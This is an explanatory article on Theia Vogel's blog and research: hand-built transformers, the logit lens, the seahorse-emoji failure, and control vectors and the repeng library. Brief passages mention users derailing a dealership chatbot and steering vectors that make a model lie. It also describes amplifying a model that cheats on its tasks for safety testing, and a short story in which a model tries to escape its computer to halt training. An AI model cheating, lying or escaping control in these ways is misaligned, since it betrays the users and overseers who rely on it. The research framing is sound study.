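# vgel.me: Theia Vogel's blog on control vectors and the internals of language models

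## The author, the blog and the people around it

vgel.me is the personal website and blog of Theia Vogel, an AI researcher and programmer who posts on X as thebes (@voooooogel). It holds programming tutorials, games, short fiction and a series of posts on the inner workings of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Vogel also maintains repeng, a free software library for changing a model's behaviour by editing its internal numbers while it runs. The most widely read post explains why chatbots fall apart over a seahorse emoji that does not exist. Another line of work, on whether a model can notice that someone has edited its internal numbers, grew into a research paper in 2026.

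### From compilers to language models

The oldest posts are a programmer's notes, including instructions for packaging Jython scripts and setting up a Kinect camera on Linux, and a joke defence of the old text editor ed. Later, Vogel began building small projects from scratch and explaining how they work, such as a spinning doughnut made of text characters in 46 lines of Python and a C compiler in 500 lines.

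Vogel once studied computational linguistics, and a series from this period is about a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence. They needed one for a game in which the player learns an invented alien language. Vogel argues for hand-written grammar rules over neural networks here, because an invented language has no body of text to train on and a person can predict and analyse what rules will do. Vogel gave up on the planned five parts, decided the subject needed a book, and released the code.

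Vogel's first posts on language models are about using and testing them, not about their internals. One presents a tool that uses GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to flag words that look wrong in prose. The next starts from a Twitter thread by John Wiseman, in which GPT-3 appeared to write a Python function for Fibonacci numbers, debug it and read off the answer. Vogel noticed that the functions returned their result without printing it, so the script connecting GPT-3 to Python had nothing to pass back. GPT-3 had given a memorised answer, which happened to be right. Vogel looked for other conditions in which GPT-3 ignores its tools and found that it did so "pretty often". In a follow-up, Vogel asked whether GPT-4 writes worse code in a rare language such as Janet than in JavaScript, and whether it would have the same problem with a command language that a developer has just invented.

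The Fibonacci case shows what testing from outside can miss. The answer was correct, and a reader could tell only from the code that the model had not used its tool. Most of what a language model does has no such code to read.

Vogel next built a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, and set every number in it by hand over an evening. Vogel then wrote a survey of ways to make models run faster, followed by the 2024 post on steering models, the seahorse investigation and the introspection experiments. The C compiler came out after the GPT-4 tests, so the blog changed subject gradually.

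Vogel did most of this on the side. They had a full-time job at SecureDNA, where they built a system that screens synthetic DNA orders for potentially hazardous material, and they still advise the organisation part time. They also worked at Nous Research, which builds open-source and decentralised AI, and received a 2024 fellowship from New Science. After SecureDNA, they did independent research for a while, using computing time granted by the company Prime Intellect. *Small Models Can Introspect, Too* (Vogel, 2025) still lists their affiliation as "Independent". The Alignment Forum version is dated 21 December 2025, and in a note on vgel.me Vogel says they have now joined Alignment of Complex Systems (ACS), a research group at Charles University in Prague.

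The group's paper on the same question, *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026), followed in February 2026. It repeated and extended the blog's experiments. Vogel signed it Theia Pearson-Vogel. In August 2026 Vogel's biography still listed them as a researcher at ACS working on model personas, the characters a language model plays in conversation, such as the familiar helpful assistant.

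### How a language model works, in brief

A language model reads and predicts text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token it holds a long list of numbers, the hidden state, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a result *f* from the hidden states of the current token and the earlier ones, and adds it to the current token's hidden state *h*, so the next layer receives *h* + *f*. Information that an early layer adds can therefore still be present many layers later.

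After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state of the latest token into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. To get a token's probability, the program raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of its logit and divides the result by the sum of the same quantity over all tokens. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so a token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is about 7.4 times as likely. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again for the next one.

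Training sets the numbers, called weights, that determine what each layer computes. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the model in Vogel's introspection experiments, has about 32 billion weights and 64 layers. It is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download the weights. When a model runs only on a company's servers, outsiders can send it text, read its output and sometimes see a few probabilities. With a downloaded copy, they can also read and change the hidden states at any layer, which nearly all of Vogel's later work depends on.

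Someone who wants a model to sound cheerful can prompt it, finetune it or steer it. Prompting means writing "be cheerful" into the text that the model reads. Finetuning means training the model further on cheerful text, which changes its weights. Steering adds a fixed list of numbers to the hidden states while the model runs, without changing the text or the weights. Vogel calls the added numbers a control vector (many researchers say steering vector), which has a separate list for each layer it acts on. In symbols, *h* becomes *h* + *cv*, where *v* is the direction for cheerfulness and the coefficient *c* sets the strength. A negative *c* pushes the model towards gloom, and setting *c* to zero gives back the original model.

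### Janus, cyborgism and TPOT

People use two labels for those who experiment with language models in public. TPOT, short for "this part of Twitter", is a loose social scene on X with no formal membership. Cyborgism is a research programme named in a 2023 essay on the forum LessWrong. Its followers work closely with language models to extend their own thinking. They especially value base models, which are trained to continue text but not to behave as assistants.

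Vogel's clearest tie to this world is to Janus, a pseudonymous writer on language models. For the 2025 experiments, Vogel summarised Janus's post on how information moves through a transformer and put the summary in the model's prompt. Vogel thanks Janus for the post in the acknowledgements, and thanks Antra Tessera, Max Loeffler, xlr8harder and Grace Kind for reviewing the work. Tessera also suggested repeating the test with injections at different layers. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues thank the same four reviewers, along with Victor Godet, Wyatt Walls and Janus, for reading early results and proposing experiments. Janus therefore contributed to both the experiment's material and its review. This is ordinary in a small field, but it makes the later tests by people outside the group more valuable.

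Vogel also gave $111 to *Act I*, a project on the funding site Manifund in which people and language models talk as equal members of shared chat channels, and praised it as one of the best environments for exploring "llm textual embodiment". Its organiser, who goes by ampdot, named Janus as its "number one human member", and another donor called it one of the most important projects in cyborgism. When ampdot asked what Vogel had discovered through their "involvement", Vogel promised to try to put something together, but it is unclear how involved Vogel was.

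Vogel has a documented working relationship with Janus and a handful of reviewers, but that doesn't make Vogel a cyborgist or a member of TPOT. In their biography, Vogel jokes about spending too much time on Twitter and uses neither label. Vogel has also run a repeng workshop at Lighthaven, an event venue in Berkeley, California, that belongs to the organisation behind LessWrong, but people with many different views teach there.

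### Elven rope and two stories

Vogel uses the word "cyborgist" once, for a way of making software, in vgel.me's *Elven Rope, Ultra-High Molecular Weight Polyethylene, and LLMs*. The short essay begins with the rope that Sam Gamgee receives in *The Lord of the Rings*, which is light, immensely strong and seems to sense what its user needs. Vogel reads Tolkien as extrapolating from craft, where a rope that good could only come from a very skilled maker and would take on something of the maker's soul. Modern industry did produce the strong rope. A polyethylene line 16 millimetres thick holds more than five tons, but anyone can buy it by the kilometre and every length is the same. Handmade things had combined strength with character, but optimising hard for strength produced a rope without the character.

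Vogel claims that AI turned out to be the opposite of this, although it comes out of chip factories and enormous automated optimisation and ought to have been the extreme case. Language models have favourite colours, put little text-art cats in the code they write, and look for loopholes in company policy to help a customer. Vogel concludes that optimising over the record of human work "created an artificial artisan".

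The argument rests on anecdotes, but anyone who has used these models will recognise the behaviour. There is also reason to expect it, because a program that learns to predict human writing has to learn the habits of the people who wrote it. The analogy is weaker for manufacture. There, a language model is very like rope made by the kilometre, because a company runs identical copies of one set of weights for millions of customers.

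Vogel's fiction covers the same subject from the model's point of view. In "Gyre", a model wakes aboard a spacecraft with a quarter of its network switched off. Whenever it tries to express a certain idea, it produces the same odd symbol, because that is the nearest thing it can still express. The model compares this to the seahorse emoji. A faulty part of the ship needs a restart every 30 seconds, and the only programming language on board cannot repeat a command. The model works out that it has been here before. Earlier versions of it sent messages of 76, 79, 79 and 80 characters, the computer codes for the letters L, O, O and P, and the delayed replies serve as its only memory. The model has become the loop that the language lacks. When it switches the missing quarter back on, it remembers all the earlier rounds, switches the quarter off again and starts over. Vogel wrote the story by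 hand after reading a lot of the reasoning that models write out before they answer.

vgel.me's *WOULD YOU LIKE IT TO STOP?* is about a model that becomes conscious during training, while it is writing mathematical proofs, and finds wrong answers painful. The engineers have been careful never to give a negative reward. It does not help, because, as the narrator puts it, "pain in living creatures is not a terminal reward signal"; creatures learn it, and so has the model. It is breaking out of its computer to stop the experiment when something unexplained puts it back to sleep, and the engineers never find out.

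The stories don't necessarily express Vogel's beliefs, and Vogel does not argue in either that present models suffer. But Vogel has made a related practical proposal. Developers often run a model inside a harness, the software that gives it tools and instructions. Vogel suggested that AI companies offer a "harness audit mode", in which the model works in a harness and then reports on it, including on the harness's safety and the model's own welfare.

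### The Manifund proposal

Vogel's later plans for the blog and its tools appear in a request for money on Manifund, a website where donors fund projects in public. At the time they called themselves an independent researcher, with this work as a side project. The proposal centres on Model Diff Amplification, a technique from the AI company Goodfire. It compares the logits of a model before and after finetuning and exaggerates the difference, so that a rare behaviour that the finetuning introduced shows up often enough to study. Vogel offered more for more money:

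| Funding | Work offered | If it proved unworkable |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | A tutorial on the technique and tools for using it | No fallback stated |
| $10,000 | Also an attempt at a plugin for vLLM, a program for running models fast | Steering tools or open-ended research |
| $20,000 or more | Also steering tools, such as a vLLM plugin for control vectors | Work on EasySteer (an existing steering project), repairs to repeng or open-ended research |

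As evidence of Vogel's track record, the proposal lists 65,000 clicks on the control-vector post and 145,000 on the seahorse post. It also lists an earlier $5,000 grant, for which Vogel added control vectors to llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers.

Joel Becker had asked Vogel to apply on the recommendation of a colleague, Charles Foster. He argued for giving small grants to "AI risk skeptics" (people who doubt the more alarming accounts of where AI leads) who know models well from tinkering with them. The grants would give them time away from their jobs to do research and write it up. People who worry about AI risk and people who do not would both read the results, he argued, and everyone's beliefs would become more accurate. The click counts and the appearance of Vogel's work on the Alignment Forum make it plausible that both groups read it. It is much harder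 to find out whether anybody changed their mind, and Becker offered no way to measure it.

The word "skeptics" is Becker's. Vogel replied that they would not have thought of applying without the invitation and that they were "excited about this thesis more broadly", but neither accepted nor rejected the label. Their other writing does not settle whether it fits. In the control-vector post Vogel teases safety researchers as "RAISINs", yet they have spent years on screening for dangerous DNA and now work in a group with "alignment" in its name.

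Ten donations raised $26,402, more than the proposal's top funding tier, according to Vogel's profile on Manifund. About three months after the first donation, the whole sum was still in the account. The proposal had allowed six to twelve months for the largest version of the work. Eight months after Becker's comment, the discussion under it had no progress report, and the posts listed on vgel.me include no tutorial on Model Diff Amplification. The 2026 introspection paper does not count as a product of the grant either, because its funding statement lists the Czech Science Foundation and computing time from Prime Intellect.

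## How a model picks its next token: the handmade transformer and the seahorse emoji

### A transformer with hand-set weights

Transformers depend on attention, the step in which a layer combines information from a token with information from the tokens before it. Vogel had read a well-known illustrated guide to attention but still had no intuition for what the parts of attention do. So one evening in 2023 they took a minimal Python version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and set every weight by hand. *I made a transformer by hand (no training!)* explains the resulting model number by number.

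The task is to continue the sequence aabaabaab. Vogel had started with ababab, but the model could predict each letter of that sequence from the previous letter alone. With aab, it needs the last two letters, because b follows aa, and a follows ab or ba.

The model's vocabulary has two tokens, a and b, and it reads at most five tokens at a time. Two tokens of context would be enough to pick the next one, so the model also has to ignore some of its input. Each hidden state is a list of eight numbers. The first five record the token's position, with a 1 in the matching slot and 0 in the others. Slots six and seven record which token it is, (1, 0) for a and (0, 1) for b, and slot eight starts empty.

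The model has a single attention layer. It computes a query, a key and a value from each token's hidden state, and each of these is also a list of eight numbers. The program compares a token's query with every token's key to calculate how much weight each token gets, then adds up the tokens' values in those proportions.

In Vogel's model, a token's key has a 1 in the slot for its position in the text. Its query has 1024 in that slot and 1024 in the slot before it. The program scores a query against a key by multiplying them slot by slot and adding the products. For the fourth token, the scores against positions one to five are 0, 0, 1024, 1024 and 0. The program divides these by the square root of 8, which reduces 1024 to about 362. A mask then lowers the score of any later token so far that it gets no weight, because a model in training could otherwise use the token it is supposed to predict.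 The same calculation that turns logits into probabilities then turns the scores into weights. Because *e* to the power of 362 is so much larger than *e* to the power of 0, the fourth token's weights are 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.

The value codes a as 1 and b as −1, in slot eight. With half the weight on each of the last two letters, the sums are:

- after aa: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1
- after ab: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0
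- after ba: 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 1 = 0

So a sum of 1 means b comes next and a sum of 0 means a. A last set of weights converts the sum *s* into 1024 × (1 − *s*) for slot six and 1024 × *s* for slot seven, and the layer adds these to the token's original hidden state. The original still contains a 1 for the letter just read, which tilts the model slightly towards repeating it. Vogel picked a number as large as 1024 to drown that out. The program then reads slots six and seven as the logits of a and b:

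| Text so far | Sum | Logit of a | Logit of b | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | 1024 | b |
| aa | 1 | 1 | 1024 | b |
| aab | 0 | 1024 | 1 | a |
| aaba | 0 | 1025 | 0 | a |
| aabaa | 1 | 1 | 1024 | b |

The first row is a guess, since either letter can follow a single a. Vogel tested the model on a string of ten aabs, starting from the second letter, and it got all 27 predictions right. The model uses at most five letters at a time, so the 27 trials contain only six different inputs and are weaker evidence than they seem. But a reader can verify the model without the test by doing the sums. The model also recovers from text that breaks the pattern. After bbbbb the sum is −1, which favours a more strongly than any earlier sum, and the model continues with aabaab.

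Vogel left out several parts of GPT-2, including layer normalisation and the feed-forward network. Layer normalisation rescales each hidden state and would have turned the 1s and 0s into 1.732 and −0.577. The feed-forward network normally processes each token's hidden state after attention. Vogel also used only one attention head and one layer of attention, while real models run many heads in parallel and the largest version of GPT-2 has dozens of layers.

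The handmade transformer leaves out features its task doesn't need, which limits what it can teach. It proves that attention can carry out a rule of this kind, but gives no evidence that training would find the same solution, or one that a person could follow. In the first version of the post, Vogel had the roles of query and key reversed and the model worked just as well, so even a network this small can produce the same behaviour with different internals. The network is also an inefficient way to follow the rule. It needs about 4,000 arithmetic operations per letter, while a version Vogel wrote in assembly language needs eight instructions.

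### Storing keys and values

To write ten letters, Vogel's code runs the whole model ten times and recomputes every query, key and value each time. Their next post, *How to make LLMs go fast*, starts from this loop, which Vogel calls elegant and good enough for the toy model but far too slow for a real one. The post then surveys ways to speed up generation, from better use of hardware to clever decoding tricks.

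The KV cache is among the most important optimizations. The mask stops a token from drawing on later tokens, so text added at the end cannot change the keys and values of earlier tokens. A program can compute them once and store them. Suppose the toy model has read aaba and stored the values 1, 1, −1 and 1. When another a arrives, the program needs to compute only the new token's query, key and value. It multiplies the previous letter's stored 1 and the new 1 by one half each, adds the results to get 1, and predicts b.

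The saving grows with the length of the text. To write 1,000 tokens one by one, a program without a cache has to process 1 + 2 + ... + 1,000 tokens, or 500,500 in all, while a program with a cache processes 1,000. The model still has to compare each new token with all the stored keys, and the cache takes up memory, so long texts still need a lot of computation and memory. In the toy model, the cache stops working after five letters, because the window then slides along the text, which moves every letter to a new position and changes its key.

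The cache also means that a temporary change to a model's hidden states can still affect its output after the change ends. In the introspection experiments, Vogel steers the model only while it processes an earlier part of the conversation, then switches the steering off before it generates its answer. Any effect of the steering on the answer therefore has to come through the stored keys and values.

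### The logit lens

Anyone can look up what slot seven means in the handmade model, because Vogel assigned it. A trained model has thousands of slots per hidden state and nobody has labelled them. In 2020 the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist proposed a simple way of reading them, the logit lens, in *interpreting GPT*. Normally only the last layer's hidden state goes through the output layer, which converts it into logits. The hidden states of the other layers have the same length, so a researcher can put those through as well:

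logits at layer *l* = *W* × norm(*h* at layer *l*)

Here *W* is the output layer's table of weights, with one row per token, and "norm" is the model's final normalisation. The result is the list of tokens that the model would favour if it stopped at that layer. Nostalgebraist tried this on a version of GPT-2 whose hidden states have 1,600 numbers, and found that the readings from the middle of the network made sense.

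Before the toy model's attention layer, the logit lens gives a logit of 1 to the letter just read and 0 to the other. After that layer, it gives the model's actual prediction. But a logit lens shows only information that already points towards some token, so it misses the position, which the model needs for its task. The position is stored in the first five slots, which the output layer ignores.

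Trained models pose a further problem, because training doesn't require the middle layers to produce anything the output layer can read. The lens works decently on GPT-2 but hardly at all on GPT-Neo, an open model of similar design. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between writing systems, warns that readings from early layers are especially likely to mislead, and it analyzes only the last ten layers.

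### The seahorse emoji

Unicode, the standard that defines characters and emoji for all computers, has no seahorse emoji. On 6 September 2025, according to SeahorseBench's *Seahorse Benchmark*, an X user called @arm1st1ce posted a screenshot of ChatGPT failing to grasp this. Others began trying their own models, and the benchmark's makers had soon scored six entries for "delusion" over 360 calls. Vogel answered @arm1st1ce with an explanation on X, then expanded it into the blog post *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?*

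The post opens with GPT-5 Instant, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all struggling with the question of whether a seahorse emoji exists. Vogel also polled models with a version that allowed only yes or no. A summary by nyxt describes the results as consistent false positives, so the error starts before a model has tried to write any emoji. heise online's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* describes a long reply, full of assorted emoji, that switches between yes and no without producing a seahorse.

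*llms and the seahorse emoji* quotes two suggestions from Vogel's post for why models answer yes when asked whether a seahorse emoji exists. Many people wrongly remember one, and models may have learned this from their writing. Or models and people may both be making a reasonable generalisation from the many other sea animals in Unicode. Someone formally proposed a seahorse emoji, but the proposal failed in 2018.

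The model's false "yes" does not explain the stream of fish and horse emojis that follows, so Vogel used the logit lens to investigate. *The Model Has No Seahorse* (Spicker, 2026) summarises the finding that the model's late layers build up something that works like "seahorse + emoji". The model would write a real emoji the same way. For example, a hidden state that combines "horse" with "emoji" leads to the horse emoji. *Is there a seahorse emoji?* gives a version of this explanation, credited to Brian Huang, that compares the process to word2vec, an older technique in which adding the vectors for two words gives a vector for their combined meaning.

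The output layer then has to turn this into a token. It gives each token a logit by multiplying the hidden state with that token's row in *W*, slot by slot, and adding the products. Write the hidden state as *s* + *e*, with *s* for seahorse and *e* for emoji, and suppose the row for a fish emoji is roughly *f* + *e*. Its logit is then

(*s* + *e*) · (*f* + *e*) = *s* · *f* + *s* · *e* + *e* · *f* + *e* · *e*

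The last term lifts every emoji above ordinary words. The first favours emoji of things that resemble a seahorse, such as a fish or a horse. A seahorse emoji would beat them all, but there is none, so one of them wins. (In practice many emoji take several tokens, and the model has to get through this more than once.)

The wrong emoji is now part of the text, and the model processes it like any other token. When a fish appears where a seahorse should be, the likely next step is some kind of correction, followed by another attempt that fails for the same reason. Spicker describes a cascade in which each wrong answer leads the model to a different one, until it falls into a cycle or stops trying. More rarely, it backtracks after a few words of commentary. Nothing in the text shows that an attempt will fail until the model has written an emoji.

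Futurism treated the episode as sycophancy, with ChatGPT bending the truth to please its user. That might have contributed to why it first said yes, but it explains the loop poorly, since a series of wrong animal emoji, each followed by an apology, doesn't please the user.

Spicker's argument goes further than Vogel's and is hard to accept. It holds that the model's knowledge of the world is correct here and that the fault lies entirely in the output vocabulary, so no amount of factual training would fix it. But "There is a seahorse emoji" is a false statement about the world, and a model could answer "no" with ordinary tokens. The gap in the vocabulary matters only because the model already has the facts wrong. Factual knowledge also seems to help, since heise online got relaxed, correct answers from Gemini and Meta AI, both of which had information about the blog post.

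### How much the readings prove

The last step of Vogel's explanation is arithmetic. The final hidden state and the output layer determine the logits exactly, and if no seahorse emoji exists, something else must score highest. The claim about the earlier layers is uncertain. A lens reading of "seahorse" and "emoji" shows that the information is there in a form the output layer can partly decode, but not that later layers use it to choose the fish. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026), which uses the lens to follow a model's shift into Japanese, cautions that such evidence is suggestive, not causal.

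Researchers can test for causes with patching, where they copy a hidden state from one run of a model into another and see whether the output changes. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) used both the lens and patching on the same prompts to find where a model settles on the language it will write in. On English-to-Russian prompts, the lens gave Cyrillic characters a probability of at most 0.10 up to layer 23, then 0.38 at layer 24 and 0.97 at layer 33. The patching results mostly matched the lens on which layers mattered, so a lens can find the right layers, but patching was needed to confirm them.

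The same study shows why it is risky to read a middle layer as the model's plan. When the target was Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian, the probability of English function words rose to 0.47 at layer 22, which would have suggested English output, but fell back to 0.03 by layer 33.

The lens's results also depend on which layer and token it is applied to. *The Elephant in the Question* (2026) tried to read the names of objects from the hidden states of models that produce both text and pictures. At one chosen layer, the name was rarely among the lens's ten most likely tokens. At the best later token, the lens found the name in most of the questions for one model, SenseNova-U1. The paper also tested two refinements of the lens. The tuned lens learns a correction for each layer and applies it before the output layer. The J-lens translates the hidden state using an estimate,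 averaged over many texts, of how a change at a given layer affects the last one.

It is not yet clear how much better the J-lens is. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reports reproducing the core claims of the work behind the J-lens in Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* reports failing to do so in GPT-2, an older model. In one comparison, the J-lens seemed to do better at 7 of 11 layers, but its top readings across all the prompts included only nine different tokens, all of them filler. A lens can score well just by naming common tokens. This probably didn't affect Vogel's result, because "seahorse" is uncommon in text and too specific to be a likely accidental reading.

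The lens makes the seahorse post's explanation plausible, and the explanation fits the odd pattern of near misses very well. A direct test would be to remove the seahorse part of the hidden state and see whether the model switches to unrelated emoji, or to replace it with the part for "dolphin" and see whether the model outputs a dolphin. Either test would need an open-weight model. Llama 3 is the only open-weight model Spicker lists for the post, so the mechanism in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini is inferred from similar behaviour.

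It is also unclear whether the models of late 2026 still fail. In March 2026 Spicker still expected a wrong emoji from any of the major models, but this doesn't fit heise online's results for Gemini and Meta AI. Even a correct answer would now prove little, because a model may have read about the seahorse in training or looked it up on the web and still have the underlying weakness. A fairer test would use another nonexistent emoji that people would expect to exist, preferably one that nobody has blogged about.

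### Looking at the tokens not chosen

In ordinary use, a program picks one token at each step and discards the other logits, and with them much of the information about what else the model might have written. Vogel built logitloom, a free, open-source viewer, to study model behaviour at the level of logits. It suits cases like the seahorse emoji, where a reader can learn more from the runner-up tokens than from the chosen one.

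Model diff amplification, the Goodfire technique in Vogel's funding proposal, works with logits too. To bring out rare behaviours that finetuning has introduced, it adjusts the finetuned model's logits at each step:

amplified logits = logits after + *α* × (logits after − logits before)

The number *α* sets the strength, and at zero the result is the finetuned model. Suppose a harmful token was a millionth as likely as a harmless one before finetuning and is a ten-thousandth as likely afterwards, so finetuning has multiplied the ratio by 100. With *α* = 1, the formula multiplies it by 100 again. The harmful token is then a hundredth as likely as the harmless one, and it will probably appear within a few hundred samples.

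The formula exaggerates every difference between the two models, including accidental ones, so a high *α* can also produce nonsense. Its output can show that finetuning has moved the model towards the behaviour, but not how often the behaviour would occur in real use.

Vogel wanted to combine the technique with control vectors, and to train a single model to imitate the amplified output. Safety researchers could use such a model, for instance one that reliably cheats on its tasks, to test remedies. A remedy that worked would still need testing on the original finetuned model, where the behaviour is rare and may respond differently.

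## Control vectors and the repeng library

Vogel's post on control vectors builds on two pieces of research from 2023. In May, Turner and colleagues took the difference between the hidden states of GPT-2-XL, the largest version of GPT-2, on contrasting prompts, and steered the model by adding that difference to its hidden states. In October, Zou and colleagues published *Representation Engineering*. They used larger sets of contrasting prompts to find directions for traits such as honesty, then read those traits from the hidden states or pushed the model towards them. Both groups assumed that a model represents a concept as a direction in its hidden states, and that moving further in that direction strengthens the concept.

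Zou and colleagues mostly studied safety questions. In the January 2024 post *Representation Engineering Mistral-7B an Acid Trip*, Vogel asked how control vectors compare with ordinary prompting, and what happens if you make one for "lazy" or "high on acid". The post also introduced repeng, a library that let other people make their own vectors in under a minute.

### Making a control vector

The post's main example is honesty. Vogel's script generates contrastive pairs, which are pairs of prompts that differ only in the trait. One prompt contains the instruction "Pretend you're an honest person making statements about the world", and the other replaces "honest" with "untruthful". Both prompts then continue with the same beginning of an answer. Vogel took these beginnings from a list of about 300 simple facts that Zou and colleagues had used, and cut each fact off at many points. For example,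 one pair ends with "The" and the next with "The Earth". The endings vary so that the pairs have only the trait in common, not a topic.

The script runs the model on every prompt and records the last token's hidden state at each layer. At that token, the model is about to continue the statement as an honest or an untruthful person. The script then subtracts the second hidden state in each pair from the first. This cancels much of what the shared ending contributes, and the difference mostly reflects the trait. For each layer, the script then reduces the differences from all the pairs to a single direction *v*, using principal component analysis (PCA).

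To steer the model, repeng multiplies *v* by the coefficient and adds the result to the hidden states. In the honesty example, it does this for every token at 13 layers, from the middle of the network to near the end.

### Why PCA can find the wrong direction

PCA subtracts the mean from a set of points, then finds the direction in which they vary most. This is awkward for control vectors, because the mean difference between honest and untruthful prompts is a good estimate of the honesty direction.

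Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, the first for honesty and the second for something irrelevant. Three pairs give these differences:

(3, 0.5), (3, −0.5), (3, 0)

In all three, honesty adds 3 to the first number. Their mean is (3, 0), and subtracting it leaves (0, 0.5), (0, −0.5) and (0, 0). Only the second number still varies, so PCA returns (0, 1), the irrelevant direction.

The remedy is to centre each pair on its own midpoint before running PCA. The honest prompt then lies half the difference to one side of the midpoint, and the untruthful prompt lies the same distance to the other side. This gives six points:

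±(1.5, 0.25), ±(1.5, −0.25), ±(1.5, 0)

Their mean is already zero, so subtracting it in PCA changes nothing. The first number ranges from −1.5 to 1.5, while the second stays between −0.25 and 0.25, so PCA returns (1, 0), the honesty direction.

repeng offers both methods. The changelog, which Safety CLI's *Repeng* reproduces, says that version 0.3.1 added the midpoint method under the name "pca_center" and describes it as more accurate. The original method, "pca_diff", stayed the default. Vogel's later introspection experiments use "pca_center".

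The vectors in the 2024 post worked anyway, probably because real prompts bring out a trait unevenly. If the differences were (1, 0), (3, 0.5) and (5, −0.5), the honesty number would still vary a lot after PCA subtracted the mean, and PCA would find a direction within eight degrees of the right one. The old method can therefore do worse on a cleaner dataset, in which every pair brings out the trait equally.

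*Two bugs in repeng*, a post by a blogger called bamdad, describes a case where "pca_diff" failed completely. bamdad kept the positive prompt fixed ("Tell me about oceans.") and varied only the negative one. At every layer, "pca_diff" returned a direction identical to the main direction of variation among the negative prompts alone, so it contained nothing about oceans. bamdad doesn't claim that this happens with ordinary pairs, where both prompts vary. The second bug affects ordinary pairs too. repeng's PCA uses random numbers without a fixed seed, so two runs on the same data can give different vectors. The difference is small for strong concepts, but for weak or abstract ones the cosine similarity between runs (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) fell to between 0.52 and 0.90. bamdad reported both bugs to the project and submitted a one-line fix for the second.

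An even simpler method skips PCA and uses the mean of the differences, which in the toy case gives (3, 0), the right direction and size. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, prove that adding this vector brings the negative examples as close as possible, in squared distance, to their positive partners. That is a basic property of means and doesn't guarantee better behaviour, so their experiments matter more. They steered a 7-billion-weight Llama chat model towards seven behaviours and tested it on questions with two possible answers. The mean beat PCA on all seven. On corrigibility, meaning willingness to accept correction, the steered model chose the intended answer 90% of the time with the mean and 68% with PCA. On self-awareness the figures were 80% and 32%, so PCA did worse than guessing. The gap may be smaller for Vogel's pairs, which share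 the same ending. Im and Li's pairs ended in different answer letters, which adds variation unrelated to the behaviour.

### Steering Mistral-7B

Vogel tried the method on Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from the French company Mistral AI. To test the honesty vector, they asked what the model would tell its boss if it was late for work after a party:

| Coefficient | What the model would tell its boss |
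|---|---|
| 3 | Repeats that a global pandemic has caused a global pandemic |
| 2 | Admits what happened and apologises |
| 0 (no steering) | Apologises and blames "unforeseen circumstances" |
| −0.3 | Apologises for staying out late at "a social gathering" |
| −1.5 | Says the party was a work event |
| −2 | Says the sky was green and that it has a secret weapon, a pencil |

Between −2 and 2, the coefficient works roughly like a dial, and −1.5 produces a more believable lie than −2. At 3, the text breaks down. Vogel noticed that the model kept mentioning the pandemic when pushed strongly towards honesty. She suggested that the two ideas might overlap in the model's hidden states, so that pushing hard towards one also activates the other.

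Other vectors had less tidy effects. With the psychedelic vector at a strength of 1, a pitch for a TV show became a coherent "wild ride" through vibrant colours. At 2.2 the pitch began well but ended in a long string of the letter o, and at −2.2 it was about a serious and respectful journalist. The laziness vector made little difference. When asked how to reverse a list in Python, the lazy model gave one method and the hardworking model gave two. Vogel thought pairs built from coding questions would work better.

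The self-awareness vector did not isolate what Vogel wanted. The steered model described itself as a system for understanding human emotions and its own "emotional states". When Vogel put mindfulness in the prompts, the model talked like a therapist. Vogel challenged readers to find a cleaner vector. The problem is general, because a vector made from contrastive pairs captures everything that differs between the two prompts, including whatever the model associates with the words.

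Vogel based the car-dealership vector on a real incident in which people got a dealership's GPT-4 chatbot to write Python programs. Vogel gave Mistral a weak instruction to discuss only cars, then asked it for the seventh planet, insisting that the question was "car related". Without the vector, the model answered Saturn, which is both wrong and off topic. With the vector, it described the seventh car in its inventory, a "2018 Ford Must". Vogel argues that users will find it very hard to talk a model out of a control vector, because the vector acts "on every token, always". The vector kept the model on topic here, but the model made up inventory, which would be a problem for a real dealership.

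The post's oddest result is that the honesty vector, which Vogel made from prompts about the model's own honesty, also changed the model's answer about someone else's. Vogel asked the model whether a person who wants to know how to avoid prison has honest intentions. The unsteered model gave a doubtful answer. Adding the vector changed the answer to yes, and subtracting it changed the answer to no. Vogel left this as a puzzle for readers. The simplest explanation is that the vector represents honesty in general, and the question determines whose honesty the answer is about. The vector could also just make words such as "honest" more likely, and one example isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

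Nearly all the evidence in the post consists of example answers, one per setting, which Vogel chose and did not score. Vogel's settings make the model choose its most likely token at every step, so each combination of prompt and coefficient gives one fixed answer. The examples show that a vector can change what a model writes, and the changes are too specific to be accidents. But they don't show how often a vector works or how it affects the model's other abilities.

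### Steering compared with prompting

Vogel sees control over strength as the advantage of control vectors over prompts, but doesn't claim that vectors are simply better. They got a lie much like the −1.5 one by telling the model to be untruthful, but it is hard to specify in a prompt how big the lie should be, and Vogel jokes about capitalising some words. More boldly, they claim that the right vector can make a model act "however we want, as intensely as we want", and that making vectors is, if anything, easier than writing prompts.

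In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of Vogel's point that a control vector is hard to talk a model out of, because they used Vogel's own steering code. They gave three small open-weight models 11 personas, such as sarcastic, loving and malevolent, by prompting, steering or finetuning. They then told the models to drop the persona, in eight different wordings, and used a trained classifier to judge whether it was still recognisable. Prompted personas often collapsed into the usual helpful assistant. Steered personas held up much better in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B, which supports Vogel's point, but poorly in Qwen 2.5 7B. Finetuning was the most robust on average.

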